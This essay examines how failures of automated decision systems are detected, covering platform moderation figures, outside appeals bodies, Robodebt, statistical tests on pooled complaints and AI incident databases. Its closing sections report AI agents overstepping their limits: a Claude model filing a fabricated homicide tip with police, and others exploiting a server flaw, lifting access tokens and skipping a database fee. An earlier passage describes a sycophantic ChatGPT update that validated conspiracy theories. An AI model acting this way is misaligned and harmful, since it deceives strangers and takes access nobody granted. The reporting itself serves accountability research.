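The new transparency reports provide a rough one. Platforms must now state the *recall* of their automated moderation, the share of rule-breaking content that the system catches. Facebook reported a recall of 52% for the second half of 2025, so its automated systems missed almost as much as they caught. Facebook made more than 19 million automated removals in the previous half-year, and misses at that rate would run to many millions. Human reviewers would have caught some, but complaints by reporters led Facebook to remove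 only 190,252 posts.

By the method of Agarwal and colleagues, Facebook's recall could have been as high as 99% if only those 190,252 posts are counted as misses. The complaints are consistent with an almost perfect system, but the company's own estimate of its recall for the following half-year was 52%.

For wrongful removals, the two kinds of evidence are much closer. Facebook restored 3.3% of removed posts after complaints, and its reported precision of 96% implies that about 4% of automated removals were wrong. These figures would suggest that authors' appeals expose most wrongful removals, but only if Meta calculated precision independently of appeals. Subtracting Meta's overturn rate of 4.1% for the first half of 2025 from 100% also gives about 96%, so Meta may have calculated precision from restored posts, which would make the comparison circular.

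Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, after rounding, alongside its recall of 52%. Both figures can be correct if the company calculated accuracy across every post, because the vast majority of posts break no rule. A filter that removed nothing would also be close to 100% accurate. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user posts and 99.96% for advertisements, figures so far apart that they probably measure different things.

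### Appeals Centre Europe

Outside dispute bodies can check whether a platform's own reviewers reject too many complaints. One of the busiest, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, decides whether platforms have applied their own rules correctly. According to its *Transparency Report*, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It issued 10,285 decisions, but in 7,378 of them the platform had not supplied the content. In those cases the centre usually rules for the user by default.

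| Dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Share overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Platform left a post up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

A default shows only that the platform failed to send the evidence. When the centre could see the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. Counting defaults as ordinary defeats for the platform would raise the figure to 88%.

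Maynard found that outside bodies ruled against the large platforms in 85.5% of the disputes they decided in the second half of 2025, and suggested that the strongest cases may be the ones that reach these bodies, or that platforms may judge their own decisions too leniently. Rulings made by default when information is missing probably explain much of this rate. At User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, 84.4% of concluded cases went against the platform. Eder and colleagues report that where User Rights needed to see restricted content, it decided 66% of the cases by default, almost always for the user. In cases with a substantive legal review, the platform lost 72% of the time.

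Account suspensions show how missing evidence can stop people from contesting a decision. By March 2026, people had sent the Appeals Centre more than 14,000 requests to review suspended accounts, and over 5,000 were eligible. These people knew about the harm and which platform had caused it, and they had found an independent reviewer. But the centre received the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases. Its chief executive, Thomas Hughes, told Courthouse News that platforms often blame "operational limitations" (*Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*). Since the platforms decided which cases to document, the 35% overturn rate in those cases may not be typical of the rest.

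In its largest set of reviewed cases, the centre examined 1,433 posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up. It found that 1,006 of them, or 70%, broke the platform's own rules, with rates ranging from 58% at YouTube to 83% at TikTok. These were cases that somebody had thought worth taking to an outside body, so the share of all hate speech reports that platforms wrongly reject could be different.

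Three campaign groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted over 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left up, and the Appeals Centre sided with them 68% of the time. Their share of the cases helps explain why those who reported posts did better at the centre than those who wrote them, after doing much worse in Meta's internal reviews. Without these groups' disputes, the centre would still have overturned a little under 60% of decisions to leave posts up.

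The groups partly make up for the lack of individual victims who notice harmful posts. digiQ, the Slovak organisation, reported posts attacking Roma, migrants, Muslims, Jews and LGBTQI+ people, and the centre agreed with digiQ in 84% of the cases it could review. Most of the posts were in Slovak and had escaped the platforms' automated filters or never been assessed. A member of one of these minorities might see a few such posts, but an organisation can search for them. This makes its work somewhat like a police patrol, although what it finds still enters the system as complaints.

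Hearing complaints about both removals and decisions to leave posts up can also suggest which way a platform errs. For restricted goods and services, such as drugs or weapons, the centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of the 19 decisions to leave a post up. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave a post up. The people who brought these cases were not a random sample, so the pattern is only a clue that platforms may be too strict about restricted goods and too lenient about hate speech.

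Few users take disputes to outside bodies. They submitted 14,989 in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms had decided themselves.

### Whether reversals change the system

Winning at a dispute body may not change the outcome even in that one case. In March 2026 the Appeals Centre reviewed 20 racist comments about Black football players on Instagram and found that all of them broke Meta's rules, but several stayed online. Of more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaign groups, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in close to 90% of cases, and Meta did so in about 13%. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation services, so all have an interest in a larger role for outside review. Still,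 the law is the same for both platforms, so it can't explain such a large difference between them.

Internal appeals can lead more directly to changes in the software. Meta monitors how often users appeal each automated tool's decisions and how often they win, and its engineers may investigate if the numbers look abnormal. They can send a sample of the tool's recent decisions to human reviewers or withdraw a tool that is clearly broken. One of Meta's systems keeps a list of images, texts and videos that reviewers have judged to break the rules, and removes copies of them. If a harmless picture gets onto that list, the system will remove every copy, but correcting the one entry stops all the removals.

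A reversal can lead Meta to repair a systemic fault, although the company doesn't report how often this happens. The method can miss old faults, because a filter that has always made the same mistake may produce appeal figures that look normal. Meta's description also mentions only appeals by authors. If engineers don't monitor complaints from people who report content in the same way, the feedback will mostly correct filters that remove too much rather than too little.

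A small number of cases reach the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review difficult decisions and advise on its policies. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* tracks 326 recommendations that the company had responded to by the end of 2025. These recommendations can change the rules for everyone, but Meta can respond to one without promising to act on it.

The Appeals Centre has no comparable role in its decisions, which deal with individual disputes and don't include general observations about policy. Hughes has still drawn some lessons from them, and he attributes many of the mistakes to poor attention to context, limited language expertise and users who evade filters by replacing letters in slurs with symbols. He leaves regulators to decide when such a pattern amounts to a systemic breach of the law, which depends on pooling many complaints. The centre has given the Commission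 and national regulators examples from the three campaign groups for a report on systemic risks.

Regulators have used complaints in one investigation. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, referred dozens of them to the Commission, which was examining Meta's reporting and appeal tools. The resulting preliminary finding concerned how Meta handles complaints, not the accuracy of the filters people were complaining about.

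## From single complaints to faults in the system

A successful challenge may not fix the fault that caused it. For example, a lender may approve a loan applicant who contests her rejection but not correct the model. The lender may prefer this, because admitting a general fault could mean reopening thousands of old decisions. A reviewer who sees one file at a time may never learn how many others contain the same mistake.

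Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, shows how long a fault can survive in this way. A tribunal rejected the scheme's method hundreds of times, yet the government used it for years.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but few automated systems are as well documented. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), obtained more than 958,000 government documents. The overview chapter of its report, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains the method.

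Australian law bases many welfare payments on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office has only the employer's total for a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt compared the tax records with the income people had declared, and the government asked them to explain any discrepancy online. If someone didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights. When this average exceeded the person's allowed income, the system treated the person as overpaid and created a debt.

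Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Her total is $26,000, so averaging gives her $1,000 in every fortnight of the year. She appears to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and she gets a bill.

Before Robodebt, staff treated such discrepancies as a reason to investigate. They checked about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details when necessary. The new scheme was meant to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff time as possible. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in its online version, had debts based on averaging.

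The government had evidence of the fault before the launch. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, compared averaged debts with manual calculations in 2014 and found that just over 95% differed, though this includes differences of any size. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, also warned that averaging might not comply with the law. These checks covered much of what an audit before release would cover, but officials still went ahead, and their proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging.

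### Hundreds of rulings, one case at a time

Many people had trouble with the early steps of contesting a debt. Letters went to old addresses, so some people first heard of a debt from a debt collector. The notices didn't explain the calculation. Those who persisted could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal.

On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with averaged debts and 114 in which it accepted averaging. A minister's statement in the Department of Social Services' *Questions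 on the Robodebt Royal Commission* gives 424 instead of 431.

On the higher count, averaging failed in 79% of these cases. Anyone who had compared the rulings would have had strong evidence of a systemic fault, even though there was only about one ruling for every 700 people who eventually got a refund.

The Department of Human Services did what the tribunal ordered in each case but otherwise ignored the rulings. One of its lawyers found no legal error in Carney's first decision, so it didn't appeal. An appeal would have made the dispute public, but the tribunal's first tier heard cases in private and did not publish its rulings. The next person with an averaged debt therefore could not cite Carney's reasoning, and other tribunal members might not know of it. The department used the resulting disagreement among members to justify carrying on, although the Commission found that the 114 decisions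 in its favour hadn't considered the relevant law.

Nobody had the job of looking for a pattern. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch testified that its 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (about 33 per person).

Outside pressure also failed for a long time. By January 2017 newspapers and social media were full of accounts of wrong debts, and the main association of welfare charities had written to the minister about averaging. But in April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported that the system's rules were accurate, and ministers cited the report against their critics. In August 2018 a law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but officials never had the draft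 completed.

Two lawsuits ended the practice. After a woman named Masterton went to the Federal Court in February 2019, the government recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, sued in June. The government's most senior legal adviser then concluded that averaged data alone could not establish a debt, and the government settled Amato's case, agreeing to a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, it announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged tax data alone. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

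Robodebt is an extreme case because the Commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. A company might be glad to fix a fault it learned of from complaints, but when rulings are unpublished and each case is handled separately, a fault can persist even if everyone acts in good faith. Equifax, for example, had no process for noticing that many disputes came from the same lender's mistake.

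The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the departments identify tribunal decisions with wider importance and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle. But the tribunal reforms can help only after somebody has appealed and won. Statistical methods could find a pattern earlier, in the complaints.

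### Testing reports as they arrive

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find groups of people whom a system harms more than others. People who think the system has harmed them report it, along with a few facts about themselves, such as their age and sex. Whoever collects the reports must already know each group's share of the system's users. If women over 65 are 10% of users but send 30% of reports, they are overrepresented by a factor of three.

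The administrator chooses a factor β and checks whether a group's share of reports is more than β times its share of users. Reports come in one at a time, and the administrator wants to raise an alarm as early as possible. But running an ordinary statistical test after every new report will eventually produce a false alarm by chance. A *sequential test* accounts for this repeated checking.

One of the sequential tests in the paper works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. If a group's share of users is m, each report multiplies the gambler's money by

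1 + λ(x − βm)

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ (lambda) is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. The method adjusts λ in light of earlier reports. If the group's share of reports is no higher than βm, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $10 is at most one in ten, no matter how long the betting goes on. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the group is overrepresented.

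Testing more groups creates more chances of a false alarm, so the administrator must raise the target as the number of groups grows. With 29 groups, setting the target at $290 keeps the chance of any false alarm across all of them to at most 10%.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, so the limit is 20% of reports. With the largest bet, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8, and every other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group actually sends half of all reports, the gambler typically reaches $290 after about 31 reports. If it sends 30%, reaching $290 takes about 200 reports even with the best choice of λ. As in an audit, small excesses take much longer to confirm. If two groups are equally overrepresented, the test tends to detect the larger one first.

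Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and replayed the reports in order of arrival. With β set to 2, the betting test raised an alarm for men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and for boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Both groups are now known to face a higher risk.

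This was easier than discovering an unknown side effect, because the researchers selected reports that mentioned myocarditis, which doctors had already begun to suspect in early 2021. Once someone had chosen the condition, the test would have shown who was most affected, possibly sooner than the studies that established it.

The second trial used US mortgage applications from 2019, where journalists had found racial gaps in approvals among applicants with similar finances. It covered about 183,000 applicants at three large lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. An applicant counted as harmed if refused a mortgage despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No reporting system existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated one under three assumptions about which refused applicants would use it. The table gives averages over 100 runs of the betting test.

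| Who reports | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Harm rate of first group flagged | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Harm rate of first group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 times average | 16,425 | 1.98 times average |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 times average | 9,977 | 1.89 times average |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 times average | 4,629 | 1.76 times average |

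One of the 100 runs behind the figure of 16,425 raised no alarm within 40,000 reports. A more conservative test never raised an alarm under the same conditions. Another test needed far fewer reports but was less reliable. When β was 1.6 and most reports came from applicants with poor finances, the first groups it flagged had a harm rate only 1.05 times the average.

The middle row matters most for faults that no single victim can see. A refused applicant only has to know that the lender said no, because comparing groups can then reveal the discrimination. Pooling can therefore make up for a failure at the noticing step, as long as people have some reason to report an ordinary refusal. In the first row, 90% of the simulation's refused applicants with healthy finances reported, probably far more than would in reality. If everyone reported a tenth as often, the test would need the same number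 of reports, but collecting them would take ten times as long.

### When some groups report more readily

A group can be overrepresented in complaints because the system harms it more often or because its members are more willing to complain. Either could explain the higher dispute rate for car loans in majority-Black neighbourhoods.

Dai and colleagues handle this by assuming that no group files more than b times the average number of reports per actual harm. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, its rate of harm must then be at least β/b times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group suffers at least 1.4 times the average rate of harm.

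An administrator can't work out b from reports alone. In the mortgage simulation where everyone who was refused sent a report, b was 2.3, because some groups had many refusals for each refusal of an applicant with healthy finances. At β = 1.8, the guarantee is then only 0.78 times the average, which is no evidence of extra harm. The groups the test flagged actually suffered about 1.9 times the average, but an administrator without the lenders' records could not have known that.

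The test also detects only differences between groups, so it can miss a fault that harms everyone equally. It would have been a poor way to find the general fault in Robodebt. If 76% of the people in a scheme have averaged debts, their share of complaints can be at most 1.32 times their share of the scheme, even if nobody else complains, so a test with β at 1.5 could never raise an alarm. Counting tribunal rulings would have worked better.

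### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) sets out a broader scheme in which the statistical test is one option. In aggregated individual reporting, people report their experiences with one AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain results lead to action. Public collections of AI failures don't qualify because they mostly record news events about many systems.

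The informal version already exists on social media. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it so sycophantic that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts roughly counted how many people had the same problem. Accounts of users who developed delusions over weeks of conversation appeared on Reddit at around the same time, but led to no comparable action. That problem was harder to fix, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, but it was also less suited to a short, funny post. A formal system would collect such reports in one place.

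The designers of a reporting system would first have to decide who may report. If only users can, a chatbot's effect on someone who is losing touch with reality may go unreported, since that person may see nothing wrong. Letting friends and relatives report too would help. For software that writes up doctors' appointments, both staff and patients could report.

They must also choose what to collect. The mortgage test needs only a few demographic facts, while a chatbot developer would want the transcript. More detail makes a fault easier to reproduce but takes longer to provide and may expose private information. Free text can reveal problems that the form's designers did not anticipate, but somebody then has to sort thousands of differently worded reports into types.

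Who collects the reports affects what can happen next. A developer can connect a rise in reports to a particular update and reverse it, but it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. A hospital that buys an AI product can change how its staff use it and press the supplier to fix it. A regulator or charity can publish what it finds or support a lawsuit, but it can't change the software and may know little about how people use it.

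Dai and colleagues want the administrator to decide in advance which results would trigger action. They contrast VAERS, whose staff look for unusual patterns across reports, with the CFPB's complaint database, which mainly passes each complaint to the company it is about. They know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing those complaints together. That finding probably understates the database's influence, since the three big credit bureaus began to answer most complaints properly in the year the agency criticised their responses. Still, the two systems have different purposes, and a company can close every complaint it receives without anyone checking what the complaints have in common.

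### The comparison with drug safety

Drug regulators have pooled reports of side effects for decades, often without knowing how many people take a medicine. One way they work around this is to compare the reports about one drug with the reports about others. If 5% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage and only 1% of the reports about other drugs do, the difference is a reason to investigate. The comparison doesn't give the risk per patient, and news coverage can distort it by prompting people to report the side effects they read about.

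The same comparison could work for AI if one database held complaints about several products, sorted into the same categories. A regulator could then check whether wrong medical advice makes up an unusually large share of the complaints about one chatbot. If the database covers only one product, the regulator can't make this comparison but could compare one version with the next.

AI developers have one advantage over drug companies, which is that their servers record every use. The missing denominator is therefore mainly a problem for outsiders, and the developer could give them the figures. Still, a developer may know it has ten million users without knowing how many are over 65. Even the vaccine trial had this problem. Government figures gave vaccination rates by age and by sex but not for the two combined, so Dai and colleagues multiplied them, assuming that the balance of men and women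 was the same at every age. An error in that assumption would make a group look overrepresented when it isn't, or hide one that is.

Vaccine reports also have advantages that most AI complaints lack. A patient knows the date of the injection, a doctor can diagnose myocarditis, and manufacturers and health professionals are required to file some of the reports in VAERS. Few people harmed by a chatbot's advice will have seen a professional who is obliged to report it.

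In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues draw on health and transport to propose a partial remedy. They would make reporting compulsory for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for less serious ones. A broader duty might discourage companies from cooperating or overwhelm the agency with poor reports. Lawmakers would also have to set deadlines and decide who receives the information and what penalties or legal protections apply. Developers would have to report severe events even if no victim complained, but they could only report events they knew about.

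### Organised campaigns and unwilling developers

The limit on false alarms covers only those caused by chance, not those caused by people who file false reports on purpose, and the betting test could be easy to fool. In the example with a group that makes up 10% of users, about ten fake reports in a row when the database is new would push the gambler past $290. The flood of credit complaints suggests that organised or automated reporting is a real concern.

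Dai and colleagues accept that manipulation and low participation are serious problems, but see them as design problems that only a working system can resolve. The administrator could check a sample of reports, ask for a transcript, or place a reporting button inside the product. Sampling seems the most useful, because it could also help estimate how readily different groups report. If an alarm leads only to an investigation, a false one wastes investigators' time but doesn't condemn a sound product. A determined campaign could still trigger enough investigations to delay work on a real fault.

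Getting anyone to act on a genuine alarm may be harder. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation collected reports from YouTube users through a browser extension. It found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching, and that non-English speakers were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. Such projects also tend to depend on grants, and several have closed.

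A public alarm might embarrass a company, and a legal duty to respond would put more pressure on it, but someone must enforce that duty. While Robodebt was running, Australian law required the head of the Department of Social Services to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions.

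## AI incident databases: who notices first

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures from every industry, whoever noticed them. Most of their records come from news articles, so they depend on what reporters hear about and choose to publish. This limits their use for comparing audits with complaints, though they often include how a failure came to light.

### How a failure becomes a record

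The databases collect *incidents*, events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on a definition as of July 2025. They distinguish an incident from an *issue*, a flaw that could lead to an incident. If a lender's model treats parental leave as unemployment, the issue exists once training ends, but no incident occurs until a parent applies for a loan.

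AI incident databases leave out the successes of audits done before release. If an auditor finds a flaw in a lender's model and the lender corrects it before using the model, no incident occurs. Because the databases record only failures that occurred, they can't be used to count the failures that audits prevented.

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a link to a public account of an incident, usually a news article. Editors decide whether the account fits the database's definition of an incident and whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing record. They generally rely on the published account instead of investigating the event themselves. A copy that researchers analysed in 2026 contained 1,365 incidents.

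The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) also takes submissions from the public and filters them before publication. Its scope is wider and can include a public dispute about a system that has not yet hurt anyone.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to compile its AI Incidents Monitor. The software scans news articles from around the world, picks out those that seem to describe AI incidents, and groups articles about the same event. It can process far more articles than volunteers could read, but it may count events that a human editor would reject.

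The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by type of risk and severity of harm. This makes trends easier to see but adds no incidents, so finding the same trend in both sources is not independent confirmation.

Records also differ widely in how much harm they cover. A scheme as large as Robodebt would normally be recorded as a single incident, and so would one bad answer from a chatbot. The number of records is therefore a poor guide to how many people AI systems have harmed.

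Wei and Heim mainly criticize these databases for often lacking the information that engineers would need to prevent a repeat. A news article about a chatbot's dangerous advice may quote the advice but is unlikely to include the model's exact version, hidden instructions or logs. The developer has all of these but has little reason to send them to a volunteer project. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, not industry or government.

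Wei and Heim compared AI with nine American industries where accidents can be serious, and found that eight have reporting systems beyond independent databases. A national directory of dam incidents, for example, draws on federal programmes, dam engineers, professional organisations and private collections. Information about pesticide injuries comes from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories, among others. No single group sees all the harm from a pesticide, and the same is probably true of a chatbot that people use for everything from homework to medical advice.

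### What reaches the news

Somebody has to notice a failure and connect it to an AI system before it can enter a database that relies on news reports. Contesting a harm starts with the same two steps, so these databases miss many of the failures that contestation also misses.

The story must then interest a reporter, and reporters favour what is new or strange. The first lawyer who cites court cases that a chatbot invented will get more coverage than the hundredth, so records of a failure may become rarer as the failure becomes more common. Conversely, if newspapers assign more reporters to AI, recorded incidents may rise even though the systems are no worse. Failures in places where few reporters cover technology are probably underrepresented.

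Some failures become news even though no victim could have noticed them. For example, a medical algorithm selected too few Black patients for extra care. In an incident database, that discovery would be attributed to outsiders, but they were researchers using an auditor's method.

Bad publicity also gives a company more reason to withdraw a product than a private complaint does, as OpenAI's quick reversal of its sycophantic ChatGPT update suggests. Recorded incidents may therefore be much more likely to end in a correction than failures in general.

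### Who found 480 failures

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to study what companies do when their systems fail. Of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, internal monitoring detected 24, or 5%. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings.

The 480 incidents are about a third of the 1,365 in the database. Mumtaz and colleagues first used a text search and manual review to keep 1,123 that were relevant to the governance of systems already in use. They then excluded malicious misuse and pure misinformation, which left 568. Two more rounds of review removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases that did not fit their question. The 5% figure therefore excludes many incidents in which someone deliberately used AI to hurt another person.

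The study mainly looked for signs that companies had followed nine provisions across the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For each provision that applied, automated coding labelled an incident "compliant", "partially compliant", "non-compliant" or "insufficient evidence". The coding used database fields, such as the detection method, and searched the attached reports for keywords. Words about a recall, suspension or shutdown, for instance, counted as evidence that a company had withdrawn a system.

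Keyword coding makes it practical to check hundreds of incidents against many provisions, but it can misclassify them. An article may mention a suspension because a school suspended a pupil, or describe a withdrawal in words that are not on the list. Choosing keywords carefully can reduce such errors, but it cannot recover information that the reporter left out.

The GDPR requires organisations to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data in advance, and Mumtaz and colleagues found evidence of such an assessment in only 0.4% of incidents. Organisations often keep these assessments private, and a reporter writing about a wrongful arrest or a faulty chatbot has little reason to ask for one, so the low figure is better evidence about what news articles contain than about how many companies did the assessment. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, and treat missing documentation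 as a weakness in public accountability whether or not a company did the work.

In 57.5% of incidents, there were signs that the system had been recalled, suspended or removed, mostly after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. These failures had already attracted public attention, and withdrawing a system does not necessarily correct the fault, so the figure is only weak evidence that challenges often reach the last step of the contestation chain.

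### A comparison that is partly circular

Mumtaz and colleagues call the gap between internal and external detection their most consequential finding. They classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partially compliant with the AI Act's requirement to monitor systems after release, compared with 5.3% of the others. They suggest that monitoring may directly help improve compliance, but warn that companies with good monitoring may simply be better run.

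A more basic problem is that their measure of monitoring includes how the failure was detected. If a company's own monitoring found a failure, that counts as evidence that the company had monitoring, so some gap between the two groups was almost certain. The significance test doesn't help, because it can rule out chance but not a link that the coding created.

The gap was much smaller on the NIST framework, which covers responses, communication and withdrawal as well as monitoring. About 96% of the internally detected incidents showed at least moderate alignment with it, compared with 58% of the rest. This comparison is less circular, but it still includes only 24 internally detected incidents.

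"Non-compliant" does not mean that a company broke the law. European lawmakers adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so it could not have applied to a failure in 2020, and the database includes incidents from around the world.

There was some evidence of monitoring in 21 of the 24 internal cases and about 24 of the 456 external ones. Outsiders therefore brought to light about half of the roughly 45 incidents with such evidence. In the cases outsiders revealed, the company was apparently watching its system but either missed the failure or did not announce it first.

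### Why outsiders don't catch 95% of failures

The study's 480 incidents are only the failures that became public, so they don't show that outsiders catch 95% of all AI failures and companies 5%. How a failure is discovered strongly affects whether the public hears of it. A user who posts a screenshot of a chatbot's mistake makes it public immediately, while an engineer who notices the same mistake in a log may fix it that afternoon and tell only a few colleagues.

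The database has 19 external discoveries for each internal one. If a failure found by an outsider is k times as likely to reach the database as one found by a company, there are actually k/19 internal discoveries for each external one. The same database is therefore consistent with companies finding 5% of all discovered failures (if k is 1), half (if k is 19) or 90% (if k is 171).

Nobody has a good estimate of k. Mumtaz and colleagues agree that the database probably underrepresents failures that companies detect and resolve before anyone else hears of them. A larger sample wouldn't solve this problem, because it would still omit those failures.

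A confidential reporting system could reveal some safety problems that would otherwise go unreported. Wei and Heim describe how the US aviation regulator has NASA run a voluntary system for reporting safety problems. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity, so people have less to fear from admitting a mistake. Few systems aim both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reports. An AI developer's staff might likewise describe a near miss to a neutral body but not to a regulator or a newspaper.

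The 95% also combines different kinds of outsider, so only some of the 456 external discoveries can count as evidence for contestation. A user who complains about a wrong answer is an affected party, but a researcher who tests a face recognition system on thousands of photographs is doing an audit, even if the system is already in use. A regulator may be acting on a complaint or on its own inspection.

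Neither percentage includes failures that nobody has found, such as a model giving slightly wrong drug doses that no patient, journalist or engineer notices. An incident database can prove that a type of failure happens, and a detailed record can show how someone discovered it. To estimate how often such failures happen, a researcher would need a random sample of uses, as with a platform's removals.

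Wei and Heim point out that some developers give users and the public no way to report harm, and that existing forms don't always ask what the harm was. This is one reason users' knowledge goes unused, and a newspaper may then be the first organisation to record a useful account of the failure.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A case from 2026 is unusually well documented because both the developer and the affected organisation described what they knew and when. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports unintended actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites. One model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder.

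The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic already sold to businesses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account that the model was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

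On July 18, at 11:27 p.m., the model was working on a police page with a tip form for an unsolved killing. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect. The message asked the police to get in touch, but the model left the name and contact fields empty.

The tip went into the police department's records, but the notification email went to spam, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). No investigator received the tip. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that officials did not explain why the system had treated the email as spam.

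Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, after 72 days. The police say the company told them on October 7, although Anthropic's report says October 8. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had been unaware of the incident until then. Once they knew what to look for, they found the submission in their tip records. In a statement, they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

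So the developer noticed first, and the police, who were the affected party, learned of the incident only because the developer told them. They had already held the evidence for 81 days. They also had staff whose job was to assess tips, while most people harmed by an AI system have no such help. The spam filter kept a false lead out of the investigation, but it also removed the most likely opportunity for someone to notice the incident.

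If a detective had read the tip, they would have struggled to trace it, because it didn't mention AI and had no sender's name. The reference to a missing description might have made them doubt it, but the public sends vague and mistaken tips too. The detective would probably have ignored it or spent some time on it, and neither would have led to Anthropic. The victim's family, or a passer-by who came under suspicion because of the tip, would have had even less chance of learning where it came from.

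The incident also complicates the usual boundary between testing and use. An AI agent with a live internet connection can affect strangers during a test, and they have no reason to know that a test is under way. A scoring model, by contrast, can't refuse anyone a loan while its developer is trying it on past applications. The tip came from an exercise inside the company, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on the market, and a later look at the logs uncovered the tip. The developer's own monitoring therefore caught the incident, rather than a pre-release audit or contestation. It did so slowly, since the log had contained the tip from the first night.

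### What else was in the logs

The other actions in Anthropic's report received less attention, although some required more skill. Bot Mutiny describes a case in which the model Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's server. It found a script there that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and sent requests directly to the server behind it. The same model used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee.

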